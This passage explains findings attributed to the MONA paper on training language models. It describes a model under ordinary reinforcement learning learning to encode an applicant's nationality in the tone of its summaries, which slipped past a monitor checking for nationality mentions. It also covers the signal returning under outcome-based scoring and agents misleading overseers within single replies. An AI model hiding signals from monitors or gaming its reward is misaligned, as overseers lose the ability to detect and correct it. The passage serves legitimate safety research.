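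With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the later decision depended on that tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With *MONA*'s method, the model performed about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its performance. The rewriting step received no reward from the later decision, so training did not encourage the model to hide a signal in the summary.

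The experimenters then scored the rewriting step by its outcome, using a frozen copy of the model to make the decision. The hidden signal returned because the frozen copy also responded to tone. *MONA* presents this as a weakness of hindsight feedback, including Liang and colleagues' method. An assistant could similarly learn to influence a simulated customer's choices through the phrasing of its advice without the evaluator noticing.

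However, the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, so, according to the paper, the method cannot solve sycophancy in individual replies. Hindsight feedback is meant to address that problem, but a developer cannot simply combine the two methods, because hindsight feedback depends on the consequences that the other method excludes.
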